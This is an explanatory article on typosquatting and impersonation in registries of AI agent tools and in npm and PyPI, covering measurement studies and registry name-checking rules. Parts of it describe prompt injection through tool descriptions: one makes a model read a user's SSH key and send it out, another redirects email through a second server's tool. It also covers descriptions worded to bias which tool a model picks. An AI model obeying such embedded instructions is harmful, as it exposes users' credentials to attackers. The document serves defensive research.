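# Typosquatting and impersonation in registries of tools for AI agents

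## How AI agents get their tools and how a name can mislead

Typosquatting means registering a name that closely resembles a trusted one to catch people who mistype or misread it. The practice began on the web and later spread to software registries, the public catalogues from which developers install packages (named, versioned bundles of code). The best known are npm, for the programming language JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A Python developer who types `reqeusts` instead of `requests` gets whatever someone has registered under the misspelled name. Since late 2024, similar catalogues have appeared for AI agents' tools. Almost anyone can publish in them, and whoever installs a tool usually relies on its name to identify it. Typosquatting is one form of impersonation, which is any way of making a tool appear to come from a publisher who did not make it, including copying text or code.

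An AI agent is a language model inside a program that can act on the model's output. The model itself produces only text. When that text includes a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. A tool is an action, or a group of actions, that the program makes available to the model. Agents come with a few tools, and more can be installed, mostly as MCP servers or skills.

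### MCP servers and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Without such a format, linking M applications to N services could take M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The application in which the user works, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is called the host. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the host. The host runs one client for each server to handle the connection. A server can be a process on the user's own computer or a remote service, according to the MCP project's architecture guide.

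Anthropic introduced the skill format later, in October 2025, and released it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder, and Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in it, `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts. The name may use only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens, up to 64 characters. The description is free text of up to 1,024 characters. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill. It loads a skill's instructions once the model selects that skill as a match for the task.

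### Registries and the names in them

Some registries host the files that users install. Many developers publish MCP servers on npm as ordinary JavaScript packages, and Smithery hosts MCP servers specifically. ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, also hosts files. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each listing as a record with an owner, versions and files. Other registries are directories that mostly link to servers hosted elsewhere. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) includes mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP among these, and nearly all the servers they list are on the code-hosting site GitHub. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), also stores only a description of each server and a pointer to its package. A directory entry therefore depends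 on a second name, the GitHub address it links to, and that address can pass to a new owner while the entry stays the same.

A tool in a registry usually has several names. The slug is the machine-readable identifier used in an install command. The display name is the title people see, and it often doesn't have to be unique. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* gives an example with the slug `gifgrep` and the display name "GifGrep". A namespace, or scope, is a prefix that identifies the publisher, as in `@owner/tool`. ClawHub needs the prefix because two publishers there can use the same slug. Registries with flat names have no prefix. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), skills registries that control their own names usually give a name to the first person who registers it.

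### From a request to running code

Suppose a user wants an agent to collect text from web pages. npm has a real MCP server for this, `firecrawl-mcp`, but the user may not know its name.

Someone who does not know a skill's name begins with a search. The catalogues are too large to read through, so a ranking formula makes the first selection. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 ClawHub offered about 64,000 skills and another marketplace, LobeHub, 288,000. ClawHub's formula adds up how close the query is in meaning to the skill's text, a bonus for whole words that match in the slug or display name, and a small term for popularity. Publishers write most of what goes into this formula, including the slug and display name. A search for "map", for example, gives `personal-map` a stronger word match than `amap-jsapi-skill`.

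Saha and colleagues tested how far added text could raise a skill's ranking. They appended about 20 word fragments of optimised text to the `SKILL.md` of each of 100 popular ClawHub skills, then ranked each altered skill against the 20 leading skills in its category. With an OpenAI model measuring closeness in meaning, the altered skill ranked in the top three 56% of the time, compared with about 14% for random placement. Popularity does little to counter this. In their reconstruction of ClawHub's ranking, the popularity term is 0.08 × log(1 + downloads), so going from 10 downloads to 1,000 raises the score about as much as going from 1,000 to 100,000.

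A person or an agent then chooses among the results. A person goes by the title, summary, publisher and download count, while an agent's model goes largely by the description. Saha and colleagues had four models choose between two skills that did the same thing and differed only in how their descriptions were worded. The models picked the one with the manipulated description in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no effect. Phrases such as "officially verified" make a skill more likely to be chosen, although any publisher can write them.

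The choice then has to be written as an exact identifier, which for an MCP server is often a line in a settings file. The Model Context Protocol project's guide for Claude Desktop gives a block of settings to paste in, with the label `filesystem`, the command `npx`, the option `-y` and the package name `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem`. Only the package name determines which code the user gets. The application later shows the user the label, which would look the same if the package were wrong. `npx` fetches and runs a package from npm, and `-y` confirms the installation in advance, so `npx` doesn't stop to let the user recheck the name. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains how to add a server from a web address, a launch command or a settings block written for another application, and tells users to verify that they trust each server first.

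If the user leaves installation to the agent, the language model writes the identifier. ClawHub's *skill installer*, for example, is a skill that lets people ask an OpenClaw agent on WhatsApp to run the install command. According to *skills registry threat models*, an agent can also call search and install as ordinary tools without involving the user. The model may copy the identifier from search results or write it from memory, in which case the identifier can be wrong.

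The registry looks up the exact identifier it receives, no matter who wrote it. If the identifier is valid but belongs to the wrong person, the installation succeeds with no visible sign of a problem. A link-only directory adds another lookup, because GitHub has to match the account and repository in the link to whoever holds them now. `npx` then starts the server on the user's machine. If the settings specify the `latest` version, `npx` fetches the newest release each time it runs.

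Even after installation, duplicate tool names can cause the wrong tool to run. With each request, the host sends the model a list of all available tools, and the model replies with the name of the one to run. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. The model chose the tool on one server, but Cursor ran the tool on the other because that server came first in the settings file. Cursor's developer classified the behaviour as a functional issue.

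### What a wrongly chosen tool can reach

Someone who mistypes a web address may land on a malicious page, but the browser keeps that page away from the rest of the computer, so an attack usually depends on the visitor typing in a password or downloading something. A local MCP server has much more access because it runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything with files that the user can. These files often include SSH keys (which log a developer in to other machines), saved browser passwords and access keys for cloud services. A skill can have just as much access, because it inherits whatever the user has already approved for the session, which may include the shell (the command line), file editing and network access.

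An installed tool also supplies text that the model reads, and that text can do harm even if the tool's code is clean. Li and Gao wrote a server with a tool for adding two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to first read the user's private SSH key and pass it along as a "sidenote". They ran attacks of this type five times for each combination of host and model. In attacks meant to misuse the host's built-in tools, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, while GPT-4o complied in 20% to 80% of trials depending on the host. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but models still need to read tool descriptions to choose a tool. In a related test, a description on one server caused the model to send email to the attacker's address through another server's tool, without ever calling the malicious tool.

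Approval prompts offer limited protection. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call that passes through the host, but not what the server's own code does once `npx` has started it. For skills, Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in which the user approves a skill based on its description, and that one approval covers everything the agent is able to do, including in later sessions. They cite a demonstration by Cato CTRL security researchers, who built a skill presented as a GIF converter that downloaded and ran ransomware.

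The damage depends on the setup. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and supplies text to the model. Claude Code offers modes that restrict access to files and the network, which would contain much of what a bad skill could do. But the skill format does not require these limits, and users have to turn them on.

### Kinds of deceptive name

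Attackers can get a misleading name into this process in several ways. The examples below use an invented payments company, Quillbank, whose genuine MCP server is `quillbank-mcp`.

| Kind | Deceptive name | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling (typosquatting) | `quilbank-mcp` | One "l" is missing |
| Added word (affix-squatting or combosquatting) | `quillbank-mcp-server` | The extra word is plausible, and the trusted name is intact |
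| Lookalike character (a confusable) | `quillbаnk-mcp` | The "a" is a Cyrillic letter |
| Borrowed namespace (scope squatting) | `@quillbank/payments` | A stranger opened the account `quillbank` on a registry that the company had never joined |
| Abandoned name taken over | `quillbank-labs/mcp` | The company gave up this GitHub account name, a stranger registered it, and old listings still link there |
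| Name that a model made up (a hallucinated name) | `quillbank-invoices-mcp` | No such tool existed until an attacker saw models suggesting it and registered the name |

A misspelling mostly catches people who type a tool's name, whereas an added word can also fool someone who reads a list of results carefully and copies the identifier correctly. The skill format limits which characters a skill's name can contain, which rules out the Cyrillic "a" but still allows the digit 1 in place of the letter "l". ClawHub prohibits one kind of borrowed namespace. Under OpenClaw's publishing rules, only the `openclaw` account can publish a package called `@openclaw/dronzer`. But someone else can register a company's account name first, and the company then has to file a claim.

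Edit distance is the usual measure of how similar two names are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Changing `stripe` to `striipe` takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. Changing `firecrawl-mcp` to `firecrawl-mcp-server` takes seven insertions, a hyphen and six letters, so the distance is 7.

The name with the larger edit distance is the more convincing one. `striipe` looks like a typo, but the developers of Firecrawl might well have chosen `firecrawl-mcp-server`, since `-mcp` and `-mcp-server` are both common endings on npm and no rule requires either one. Raising the limit to seven edits would create a new problem, because `stripe` has only six letters and every name of up to seven characters is within seven edits of it. Edit distance also misses the case of the abandoned account, where the deceptive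 name is identical to the old one and the distance is 0.

### Misleading names and stolen accounts

In all of these tricks, the attacker registers an available name and relies on a person or program mistaking it for another, without breaking into anything. Compromise of a genuine publisher's account is a different problem. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had accidentally pasted into their public listings on mcp.so, five of them still valid in July 2025. Anyone holding a valid token with the right permissions could alter the genuine server without changing its name. A user who checked every character of the name would still install the altered version, and existing users could receive it as a routine update.

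Reusing an abandoned name is a borderline case between impersonation and account takeover. Li and colleagues class it with account takeovers as "repository hijacking", which makes sense from the victim's side because the attacker inherits someone else's reputation in both cases. But registries need different remedies for the two. A registry can refuse to reissue abandoned names, and a link-only directory can check whether the account behind each link is still the one it originally listed. Neither measure stops an attacker who has stolen a working token, because they publish from the right account. Protecting the login itself, for example with two-factor authentication and tokens that expire, is the useful defence against that.

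## Lookalike packages on npm and PyPI

Registering a misleading name is usually free, so researchers can publish harmless packages under such names and measure how often people install them by mistake. The best-known test took place in 2015 and 2016. Most later studies counted real attacks instead. Their results vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about which packages are squats, meaning packages whose names people are likely to mistake for others.

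### An experiment with harmless packages

Nikolai Tschacher, then a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded packages under 214 misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby language's registry. An algorithm generated 166 of the names by listing the possible typos of two package names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. He chose the other 48 by guessing how people misspell.

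Each package contained a small program that ran during installation. It sent basic facts about the computer to Tschacher's server and printed a warning that the user had probably picked the wrong package (Edge, *Typosquatting in package repositories*, 2016). Between November 2015 and January 2016, the program ran 45,334 times on 17,289 hosts, which Tschacher counted as distinct IP addresses. The number of hosts is the better measure because Python's installer, pip, ran each package's setup script twice (Tschacher, quoted in Nuclear Monster, *Typosquatting Package Managers*, 2016).

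Tschacher recorded 15,221 addresses for the PyPI packages, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. These totals depend partly on which packages Tschacher imitated in each registry and how popular they were, so they don't show that Python developers were more careless. Edge reports that 43% of installations had administrator rights, while Help Net Security reports about half. On either figure, a malicious version could have taken full control of thousands of machines. Hardly anyone visited the web page that explained the experiment, so most users probably never noticed their mistake.

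The program also read the command history on Linux and similar systems to see which other wrong names people had tried. Besides typos, people had tried the names of modules that already come with Python, such as `urllib2`, the names of separate programs, such as `git`, and shortened names, such as `scikit` instead of `scikit-learn`. Tschacher registered some of these names in the second phase of the experiment, and they also drew many installations.

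*Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI* describes a later test in which a researcher called tweedge registered `ntlk`, which swaps two letters of `nltk`, a popular Python toolkit for processing text. In about seven months, the empty package was installed 28,839 times from 10,938 IP addresses. That is nearly two-thirds as many addresses as Tschacher reached with 214 names, although over a longer period. PyPI's maintainers then removed the package because they don't allow typosquats, even when the code is harmless.

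### crossenv and the trouble with download counts

On 1 August 2017 a user warned npm about a package called `crossenv`, which imitated the popular `cross-env`. When installed, the fake sent the developer's environment variables to the attacker. These are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords and access keys. npm traced the package to an account named `hacktask`, which had started publishing on 19 July, and removed about 40 packages.

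In its account of the incident, npm lists 38 of the packages with their downloads from 19 to 31 July. A few of the names are misspellings, such as `mongose` and `ffmepg`. Most drop a hyphen or add a common term, as in `babelcli`, `noderequest` and `jquery.js`. `crossenv` had by far the most downloads, 679, which suggests hundreds of victims.

npm's own estimate was at most 50 real installations of `crossenv`, and probably fewer. Any public package on npm typically got 30 to 40 downloads from mirrors, which are servers that automatically keep copies of the registry. The attacker had published 16 versions of `crossenv`, and the mirrors requested copies of each. At 30 to 40 downloads per version, mirrors would account for 480 to 640 of the 679. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the list. Twenty-seven of the 38 packages had 50 downloads or fewer, close to what mirrors alone would produce.

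A download count is therefore a poor measure of victims unless it is far above this background, and an attacker can raise it just by publishing more versions. Tschacher's method avoids part of the problem, because a mirror copies a package without running it and so would not have triggered the notification program. But other automated systems can run code. About 10% of the addresses that Tschacher could match to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud service, and some of those machines were probably servers that build and test software automatically. A build server is a real victim, since it may hold a company's credentials, but it looks the same in the log as a security scanner, which installs new packages to observe them and is not a victim. IP addresses also give only a rough count of people, because an office can share one address and a laptop can use several.

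The same caution applies to larger figures for harmless squats. Meyers and Tozer report in *Bewear! Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos* that a researcher at the software company HashiCorp registered variants of popular PyPI names to keep attackers from taking them. The variants differed from the original names only in leaving out hyphens or underscores, and they were downloaded more than 540,000 times in about two years. Many of those downloads may be real mistakes, but the total doesn't separate downloads by people from downloads by mirrors.

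### How studies decide what is a squat

Counting real attacks requires a rule for which packages to include. For *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues counted packages reported as malicious, excluding researchers' proofs of concept. They found 469 by searching security advisories and research blogs. Registries normally delete such packages, so the team searched mirrors and archives for surviving copies. They recovered 174, published between November 2015 and November 2019, and examined the code by hand.

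Ohm and colleagues found that 61% of the 174 malicious packages in their dataset imitated the name of an existing package. This figure may not hold for malicious packages in general. The team recovered 90% of the known malicious packages from RubyGems but only 29% of those from npm, where most of the known cases were. Many of the packages were also related. The team grouped 157 of them into 21 clusters based on shared code and dependencies, and the crossenv cluster alone contained 36 packages, about a fifth of the dataset. Counting each cluster once leaves 38 cases, so the habits of a few attackers could change the percentage substantially.

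*Analysis of 5000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, by the security company SafeDep, examined 5,576 packages from a collection kept by the monitoring company Datadog. It found 44 clear typosquatting attempts on popular libraries, less than 1% of the sample. The gap between this figure and 61% is not evidence that typosquatting declined, because SafeDep used a sample from a different source and counted only clear attempts on popular targets.

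#### Measuring names alone

In 2020, Vu, Pashchenko and colleagues examined how well edit distance could identify lookalike packages on PyPI in *Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem*. They listed 36 malicious packages from past reports, including one genuine package that attackers had hijacked. A limit of two edits caught 21. The paper gives the total once as 36 and once as 28, so the success rate is either 58% or 75%.

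PyPI had about 216,500 packages in February 2020, and Vu and colleagues found 4.2 million pairs of names within two edits of each other. Raising the limit to four edits increased the number to 215 million. Nearly all of these pairs must be coincidences.

Even a package whose name exactly matches another's can be harmless. Vu and colleagues checked the 62 PyPI packages they found with the same name as a module built into Python, and none was an attack. Seventeen were backports, which bring newer features to older versions of Python, 17 were empty, 2 were toys and 26 were old but legitimate packages that did something else. People do install packages with such names by mistake, though. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Stagg, who published 12 packages named after built-in modules and saw more than 490,000 downloads a year. That count again includes downloads by mirrors, which can't be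 subtracted.

Meyers and Tozer counted a package as a squat if its name resembled an existing package's, it contained malicious code, and it had been found and removed from PyPI. They found 40 cases from 2017 to 2020. Sixteen were misspellings and 26 exploited uncertainty about the right name, as `nmap-python` did for `python-nmap`; two did both. Their definition excludes harmless packages, but also every squat that was still online.

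#### Relying on how others described the attack

Neupane, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Typosquatting*, built a much larger dataset of 1,232 attacks reported since 2016. They included a package if an established source, such as an advisory database or a security company, had called it a security risk and described the attack as name confusion. The count therefore depends on how the sources worded their reports. A package reported only for stealing passwords would be left out, even if its name was deceptive. Companies that sell protection also have a reason to describe attacks as name confusion. The team tried to offset this by using many sources and reading the incident descriptions.

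Five researchers sorted the attacks into 13 categories. One, used only when no more specific category applies, covers names a single edit away from the target, such as `experss` for `express`. Others include added words, reordered words, changed hyphens, regional spellings and "scope confusion", in which `cicada-render` imitates `@cicada/render`. Their main finding was that 82% of the attacks fall into the 11 categories that involve a target and a more specific change than a single edit.

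That result comes largely from one campaign, in which a single attacker on RubyGems generated 722 of the 1,232 names by altering hyphens and underscores. The paper reports that without this campaign the 82% falls to 43%, but its own figures imply about 56%. Eighty-two percent of 1,232 is about 1,010 attacks, and subtracting 722 leaves about 288 of the remaining 510. Seven campaigns account for 1,077 of the cases, and in five of them most names fall into one category. The percentages therefore reflect what a few attackers' scripts produced more than what attackers in general prefer.

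Neupane and colleagues also searched npm for confusing names, regardless of what the packages contained. They searched a list of 1.8 million names from April 2022 for less popular packages that resembled one with at least 15,000 downloads a week. They flagged 360,333 pairs, excluding one-character changes, and these involved 210,741 different lookalikes. They had 64 people with programming experience rate a sample of the pairs. At least two of a pair's three raters found it potentially confusing in 45% of cases, and all three found it highly confusing in 6.1%.

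The team compared the 210,741 npm lookalikes with lists of known malicious packages and found 168 matches, or 0.08%. In a control group of 150,000 packages that their rules had not flagged, 40 were malicious, or 0.027%. Lookalikes were thus about three times as likely to be on the lists. If the definition of a squat requires known malice, only the 168 matches qualify. Some harmless lookalikes protect users. One developer registered `loadsh` so that no attacker could use it against people looking for `lodash`.

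Every dataset of malicious squats leaves out the ones nobody caught, and those omissions are unlikely to be random. A search for names within two edits of a popular package will find misspellings but miss a plausible name such as `python-ftp`, which imitated `pyftpdlib`. Packages that steal data quietly are also harder to catch than packages that reuse code from a known attack.

### Which packages attackers imitate, and for how long

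Attackers favour popular packages but also imitate less popular ones. Of the 40 squats that Meyers and Tozer collected, 11 imitated one of the 50 most downloaded packages on PyPI, which has over 200,000. Vu and colleagues measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Half of the imitated projects had more than 972 stars, but a quarter had 84 or fewer.

Bulk campaigns add to the concentration of typosquats on popular package names. Phylum's *A PyPI Typosquatting Campaign Post-Mortem* describes an attacker who registered about 900 squats of forty popular Python packages over a couple of days. The publishing itself took about an hour. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malware in PyPI, reports that PyPI had to temporarily stop accepting new uploads in March 2024 after someone mass-uploaded typosquats of popular packages. However, part of the apparent concentration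 comes from where researchers look. Neupane and colleagues searched only for imitations of popular packages, so their scan could not have found a squat on an obscure one.

Ohm and colleagues measured how long malicious packages stayed available before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, but a few long-lived packages raised the average to 209. These figures cover all the malicious packages in their dataset, not only lookalikes. The longest-lived, at 1,216 days, was an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over.

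A malicious package can survive for a long time without reaching many victims. In December 2018, an attacker uploaded `jeIlyfish`, with a capital "I" in place of the first "l" in `jellyfish`. It stayed on PyPI for a year but had only 119 downloads when it was detected, according to Vu and colleagues. It became more dangerous near the end, when the attacker published `python3-dateutil`, a second typosquat that automatically installed `jeIlyfish`. *CHASE* mentions a more widely downloaded PyPI package, which stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was available from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, or fewer than 30 a day.

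The survival figures are biased in both directions. Packages that nobody has found yet have no end date, so they are left out of the average, which makes it too short. But a registry may delete a crude squat within hours without anyone writing an advisory, and leaving out those cases makes the average too long. Evidence about victims is weaker still. The harmless experiments show that thousands of people and machines can mistakenly install a package with a well-chosen name, while npm estimated that `crossenv`, a real attack, affected only a few dozen. For most squats, a raw download count is the only public figure.

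### The scale in 2025 and 2026

Counts of malicious packages are now much larger than in any of these studies. Sonatype, which sells tools for securing software dependencies, counted more than 454,000 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. For the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) reported 21,764 more, three-quarters of them on npm, and a total of 1,346,867 since 2017. The quarterly figure is less than a fifth of the 2025 quarterly average. One person can publish many packages in an hour, so such swings are a poor guide to the danger users face. The totals also include malicious packages that don't have lookalike names.

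Sonatype's *Beyond Typos*, published in May 2026, covers 4,309 malicious packages that imitated trusted projects. Only 9% were simple misspellings. The most common tactic, at 43.6%, was to add a word to the end of a trusted name. The 20 most frequently added terms include `plugin`, `config`, `sdk` and `server`, which also appear in many legitimate package names.

Squats in this dataset gather around a few large families of software:

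| Family | Malicious packages | Genuine packages imitated |
|---|---|---|
| React (web interfaces) | 540 | 77 |
| ESLint (checking JavaScript code) | 220 | 36 |
| Tailwind (styling web pages) | 165 | 13 |
| Cryptocurrency tools | 114 | 10 |

Each family has many genuine add-ons by different publishers, so an unfamiliar name attracts little suspicion. But Sonatype's definition is broad enough to include names such as `react-plugin`, which an honest developer might choose for an ordinary add-on, and names that merely contain a trusted word. Some malicious packages will therefore count as imitations even though the attacker only meant the name to describe what the package appeared to do.

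Sonatype's *Attacking the Assembly Line* also reports a move towards more selective attacks. It counts 28 advisories about targeted malware in 2023 and 1,576 in 2025, and links the rise to greater use of impersonation. All of these figures come from a company that sells products to address the problem, so the broad trend deserves more trust than the exact numbers.

### Two predictions for agent tool registries

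If agent tool registries follow the pattern of npm and PyPI, researchers will find malicious lookalikes in a registry within a year of it passing 10,000 tools, and at least half will imitate the most installed 1% of its tools. Tools that impersonate a famous company with no tool in the registry would count against this prediction, because they exploit a reputation built outside the registry.

The record supports the part about targets fairly well, although researchers search hardest around popular names. It gives little support for the part about timing. PyPI had more than 85,000 packages in July 2016, according to a reader's comment under Edge's article, yet Tschacher had found no malicious squats in the wild during the experiment a few months earlier. Tailwind had been popular for years before attackers took much interest in it. Sonatype found no more than three malicious imitations in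 any quarter up to mid-2025, then 40 in the third quarter and 88 in the fourth. The delay may be shorter now because attackers already know the method and can automate it, but these studies contain no direct precedent for that.

The other prediction is that whole-word changes will outnumber one-letter misspellings among the malicious squats found in a registry. A whole-word change adds, drops, replaces or moves a word. For example, a squat named `firecrawl-mcp-server` would add a word to `firecrawl-mcp`. Changes to hyphens or namespaces count as neither.

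The older datasets disagree on this point:

| Dataset | Misspellings | Whole-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues, PyPI, 2016–2019 | 14 | 17 |
| Meyers and Tozer, PyPI, 2017–2020 | 16 | up to 23 |
| Neupane and colleagues, three registries, from 2016 | about 215 | about 60 |
| Sonatype, 2024–2026 | 9% | at least 43.6% |

The row for Vu and colleagues comes from sorting the names in their list, excluding four that change only punctuation or fit no single group. For Meyers and Tozer, the second figure is their 26 confusion attacks minus the three that changed only separators. The row for Neupane and colleagues is estimated from their counts for each category. Ohm and colleagues didn't report this split, but the median squat in their dataset was one edit from its target, which also suggests that small changes were common, including missing hyphens like the one in `crossenv`.

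So the prediction would have narrowly held on PyPI before 2021 but failed in the largest academic dataset, where a few campaigns supplied most of the names. Only Sonatype's recent data strongly support it. Some of the change since then may come from registries adopting name checks, because blocking close misspellings leaves attackers with longer variations.

Whole-word changes should be even more common among lookalike agent tools than among lookalike packages on npm and PyPI, because agent tools' names have interchangeable endings and an agent that copies an identifier from search results makes no typing errors. Bulk publishing could still reverse this pattern. If one attacker uploaded 900 generated misspellings to a young registry, those would outnumber all the other lookalikes there, so a fair test should also count each publisher once.

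## Name-similarity checks in package registries

Most package registries compare a new package's name with existing ones, either before or soon after they publish the package. They differ in how similar two names must be to count as a match and in how they handle matches, so one registry can refuse a name that another accepts.

### The rules at PyPI, npm, crates.io and RubyGems

PyPI has the most elaborate rules. Its code accepts only plain Latin letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, which keeps out lookalike letters from other alphabets. It then works through four steps:

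1. It refuses the names of modules that come with Python. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, dates this rule to 2017.
2. It puts the name in lower case and turns each run of dots, hyphens and underscores into one hyphen. It refuses the name if the result matches an existing project or an entry on a list of prohibited names.
3. It removes the separators altogether, changes every l and i to 1 and every o to 0, and compares the result with every existing project treated the same way. `bloom-filter` becomes `b100mf11ter`, and so does the existing `BloomFilter`, so PyPI refuses it.
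4. It looks for common typos of the 200 projects that other projects rely on most.

PyPI added the third step in December 2021. It would have stopped `jeIlyfish`, with its capital "I", but not `python3-dateutil`, which adds a digit. PyPI (2025) describes the more recent fourth step as flagging possible typosquats, so a match probably alerts staff without stopping the package's author.

npm settled on a simpler rule in December 2017, after the `crossenv` attack. As npm's *New Package Moniker rules* explains, the registry removes the punctuation from a new name and refuses it if an existing name is identical without punctuation. Because `react-native` exists, nobody can publish `reactnative` or `react.native`. npm suggests that the author publish under a personal scope instead, as in `@ceejbot/json-stream`. The rule applies only to new packages, so older pairs such as `object-assign` and `object.assign`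 remain.

npm also seems to have a broader filter whose rules it hasn't published. The documentation of *can-i-publish*, a tool for testing names, shows npm blocking `dxkit` as too similar to `degit`, `pdfkit` and `exit`. All three are two edits away, but npm can't be refusing every name that close to another, because very few short names would be left.

crates.io is the registry for the programming language Rust, whose packages are called crates. It treats hyphens and underscores as equal, according to *Checking Package Name Availability*, but an attacker could still drop the separator. In 2022 someone published `rustdecimal` as an imitation of `rust_decimal`. The code was the same except for one function, which downloaded and ran a program if it found itself on a GitLab build server, as LWN's *The malicious "rustdecimal" crate* (2022) reports. Since November 2023, crates.io has checked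 new names for resemblance to popular ones, but only after publishing them, and people review the matches.

RubyGems once placed few limits on similar names, which allowed one campaign to register 722 names with altered hyphens and underscores. It later added a check that ignores capitals, hyphens and underscores when comparing names, though the check doesn't appear to treat lookalike characters as equal.

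To compare the four, suppose the invented `quillbank-mcp` is a well-known package in each registry, though not one of PyPI's top 200. Someone else then tries to publish three similar names:

| New name | PyPI | npm | crates.io | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `quillbankmcp` (no hyphen) | Refused | Refused | Published, then flagged | Probably refused |
| `qui1lbank-mcp` (digit 1 for an "l") | Refused | Allowed by the published rule | Published, then flagged | Probably accepted |
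| `quillbank-mcp-server` (added word) | Accepted | Accepted | Published, probably without a flag | Accepted |

Every registry would accept the name with the added word, although Sonatype found this change most often in recent attacks. PyPI would also accept the misspelling `quilbank-mcp`, because the third step doesn't catch a missing letter and the fourth protects only 200 projects.

### Comparing obscure names with popular ones

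A registry could catch more squats by refusing every name within one or two edits of another, but short names make this impractical. *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) reports that npm had 9,371 packages with three-letter names in February 2020, while three lower-case letters allow only 17,576 combinations. PyPI's developers ran into the same difficulty with a monitor for similar names, which they removed because it raised so many alarms about legitimate projects.

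Taylor and colleagues narrowed the comparison. They looked only for obscure packages that resemble popular ones, and counted only changes that a person might plausibly make or overlook. Their finished tool is TypoGard, which they present in *Defending Against Package Typosquatting*. It runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a package, TypoGard takes that package and everything it depends on, leaves out whatever is already installed, and checks each remaining name:

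1. A package with at least 15,000 downloads a week passes.
2. For any other package, TypoGard looks for a popular one whose name differs by a single listed change. The changes are a doubled character (`reequest`), a missing character (`comander`), two swapped characters (`axois`), reordered words (`import-mysql`), a neighbouring key or lookalike character (`requeat`, `1odash`), and a version number at the end (`underscore.string-2`).
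3. If it finds one, it pauses the installation, shows the name the user probably meant and asks whether to continue.

Raising the download threshold increases the number of suspects on npm, even though it leaves fewer popular packages to imitate, because many well-used packages have similar names. For example, `object-assign` had 17.2 million weekly downloads and `object.assign` had 10.8 million, so a threshold between the two would make `object.assign` a suspect. The team chose 15,000 as the lowest threshold that kept the number of suspects reasonable on both npm and PyPI. Even so, about 3% of packages in each registry either had a suspect name or depended on a package that did.

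Taylor and colleagues tested TypoGard on 1,002 known squats and report that it caught 88.1%. That figure probably overstates how well TypoGard works, because 725 of the squats are from RubyGems, and nearly all of these must come from the campaign of 722 names. TypoGard caught 99.4% of the RubyGems squats. If the 88.1% covers the whole set, as the paper's description implies, TypoGard caught only about 162 of the 277 squats on npm and PyPI, or 58%. This is consistent with the result for the earlier version in *SpellBound*, which caught about 60% of npm's known squats.

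TypoGard misses some names by design. Attackers imitated `buffer-xor` with names such as `bwffer-xor`, which hardly anyone would type by accident, and catching those would have meant going back to plain edit distance. TypoGard also misses names that combine two changes, such as `cofee-script` for `coffeescript`, and its list of changes doesn't include added words.

The team estimated that TypoGard would interrupt only 0.05% of installations on npm, 0.25% on RubyGems and 0.5% on PyPI. A warning can also be useful when the package isn't malicious. For example, 63 packages depended on `loadsh`, an exact copy of an old version of `lodash` with a vulnerability that `lodash` had since fixed. The three maintainers of these packages who answered the researchers' emails had all meant to use `lodash`.

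### Why most alarms are false

Malicious lookalikes are rare, so even an accurate checker mostly flags innocent packages. Suppose a registry has 50,000 names, of which 100 are malicious lookalikes. A checker catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.02 × 49,900 = 998
- Share of alarms that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 998) ≈ 8%

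Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of correct flags to only about 9%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 47%. Once a checker catches most attacks, recognising innocent names more reliably improves it far more than catching the remaining attacks.

crates.io has published figures from real use, and they are worse than in this example. Its checker uses the same tests as TypoGard, according to the Rust Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the language. Harvey (2024), in *A typosquatting retrospective*, describes a trial that ran from 14 November 2023 to 22 January 2024. Authors published 6,799 new crates in that time, and the checker flagged 106 of them. Two were malicious, or 1.9% of the alarms.

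Reviewers found two more malicious crates by checking what else the same authors had published. The checker missed the names of another two, both from one user, and the team then adjusted it to catch similar names. Six of the 6,799 crates were known to be malicious, a base rate of about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 500 in the example. The checker wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless crates, so its low success rate was mainly due to the small number of attacks.

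The team kept the checks anyway, and expected new settings to remove about a third of the false alarms. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for the work, later reported that in roughly the first 18 months the checks had found four malicious crates as they were published, and staff had removed them before anyone really used them. For a registry with one or two alarms a day, that is worth a few minutes of someone's time, but the same judgment would not carry over to a registry with thousands of alarms a day.

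### Using metadata to clear innocent packages

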